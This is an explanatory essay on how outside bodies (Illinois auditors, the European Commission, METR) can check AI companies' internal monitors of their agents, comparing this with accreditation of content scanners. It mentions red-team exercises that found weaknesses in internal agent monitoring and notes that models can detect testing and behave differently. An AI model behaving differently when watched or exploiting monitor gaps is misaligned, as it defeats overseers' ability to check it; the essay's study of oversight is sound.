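Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. How useful the audits are for judging monitors will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they use the company's own framework, they can check whether it kept a promise to review every alarm within a day, but a promise to maintain "appropriate monitoring" would give them almost nothing to check.

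Mowshowitz recounts a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic could pass an audit against it without the auditor examining the monitors that watch its agents.

The European Commission has the strongest power. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company's documents don't establish whether it complies, the AI Act lets the Commission request technical access to a model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

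The Act lets the Commission examine models, and a misuse classifier is usually separate from the model it protects. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. If a provider relies on a monitor to do that, the Commission has a good argument for examining the monitor too.

The Commission has a weaker claim to access monitors inside the laboratory. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this covers an unreleased model like Model 2, even if its staff rely on it every day. The Commission could then have the most trouble getting access to the monitors that METR reviewed.

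### How this differs from accrediting a scanner

METR's October review shares the main weakness of Ofcom's accreditation scheme, because both judge a company's evidence on paper. A reviewer can find gaps in the argument that way, but not faults the company doesn't know about. AI companies have nevertheless allowed some hands-on testing, which Ofcom's scheme does not require. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports a similar exercise that found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before changes that were then in progress.

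Unlike scanned photographs, recent AI models can often detect when they are being tested, and they may behave differently as a result. This weakens any certificate based on hands-on tests alone.

Both kinds of check also go out of date. An accreditation under the British proposal would last four years, but AI companies change their models and monitors much faster than that. Anthropic's August report described the situation as of 15 July, and METR's review of it appeared on 20 October. By then METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

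In its June progress report, METR (2026) prefers periodic assessments of a company to assessments of each model at release. Periodic assessments suit monitoring better, because the same monitors may watch several models and a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months, so even periodic reviews leave long gaps unless the company also tells evaluators when it changes a monitor. Embedded evaluators could in principle notice such changes as they happen.

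Secrecy makes both content scanning and AI monitoring hard for outsiders to check. Keeping a hash list secret protects victims, while AI companies' secrecy partly protects their business and so can also hide embarrassing results.

An outside audit like NCMEC's would not work for an AI monitor, and neither would the cryptographic proofs proposed for hash lists, because the monitor assesses new behaviour and has no list of correct answers. METR's right to disclose redactions is a partial substitute. METR can tell the public that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it, but anyone who doubts METR's reading of the hidden evidence cannot check it.
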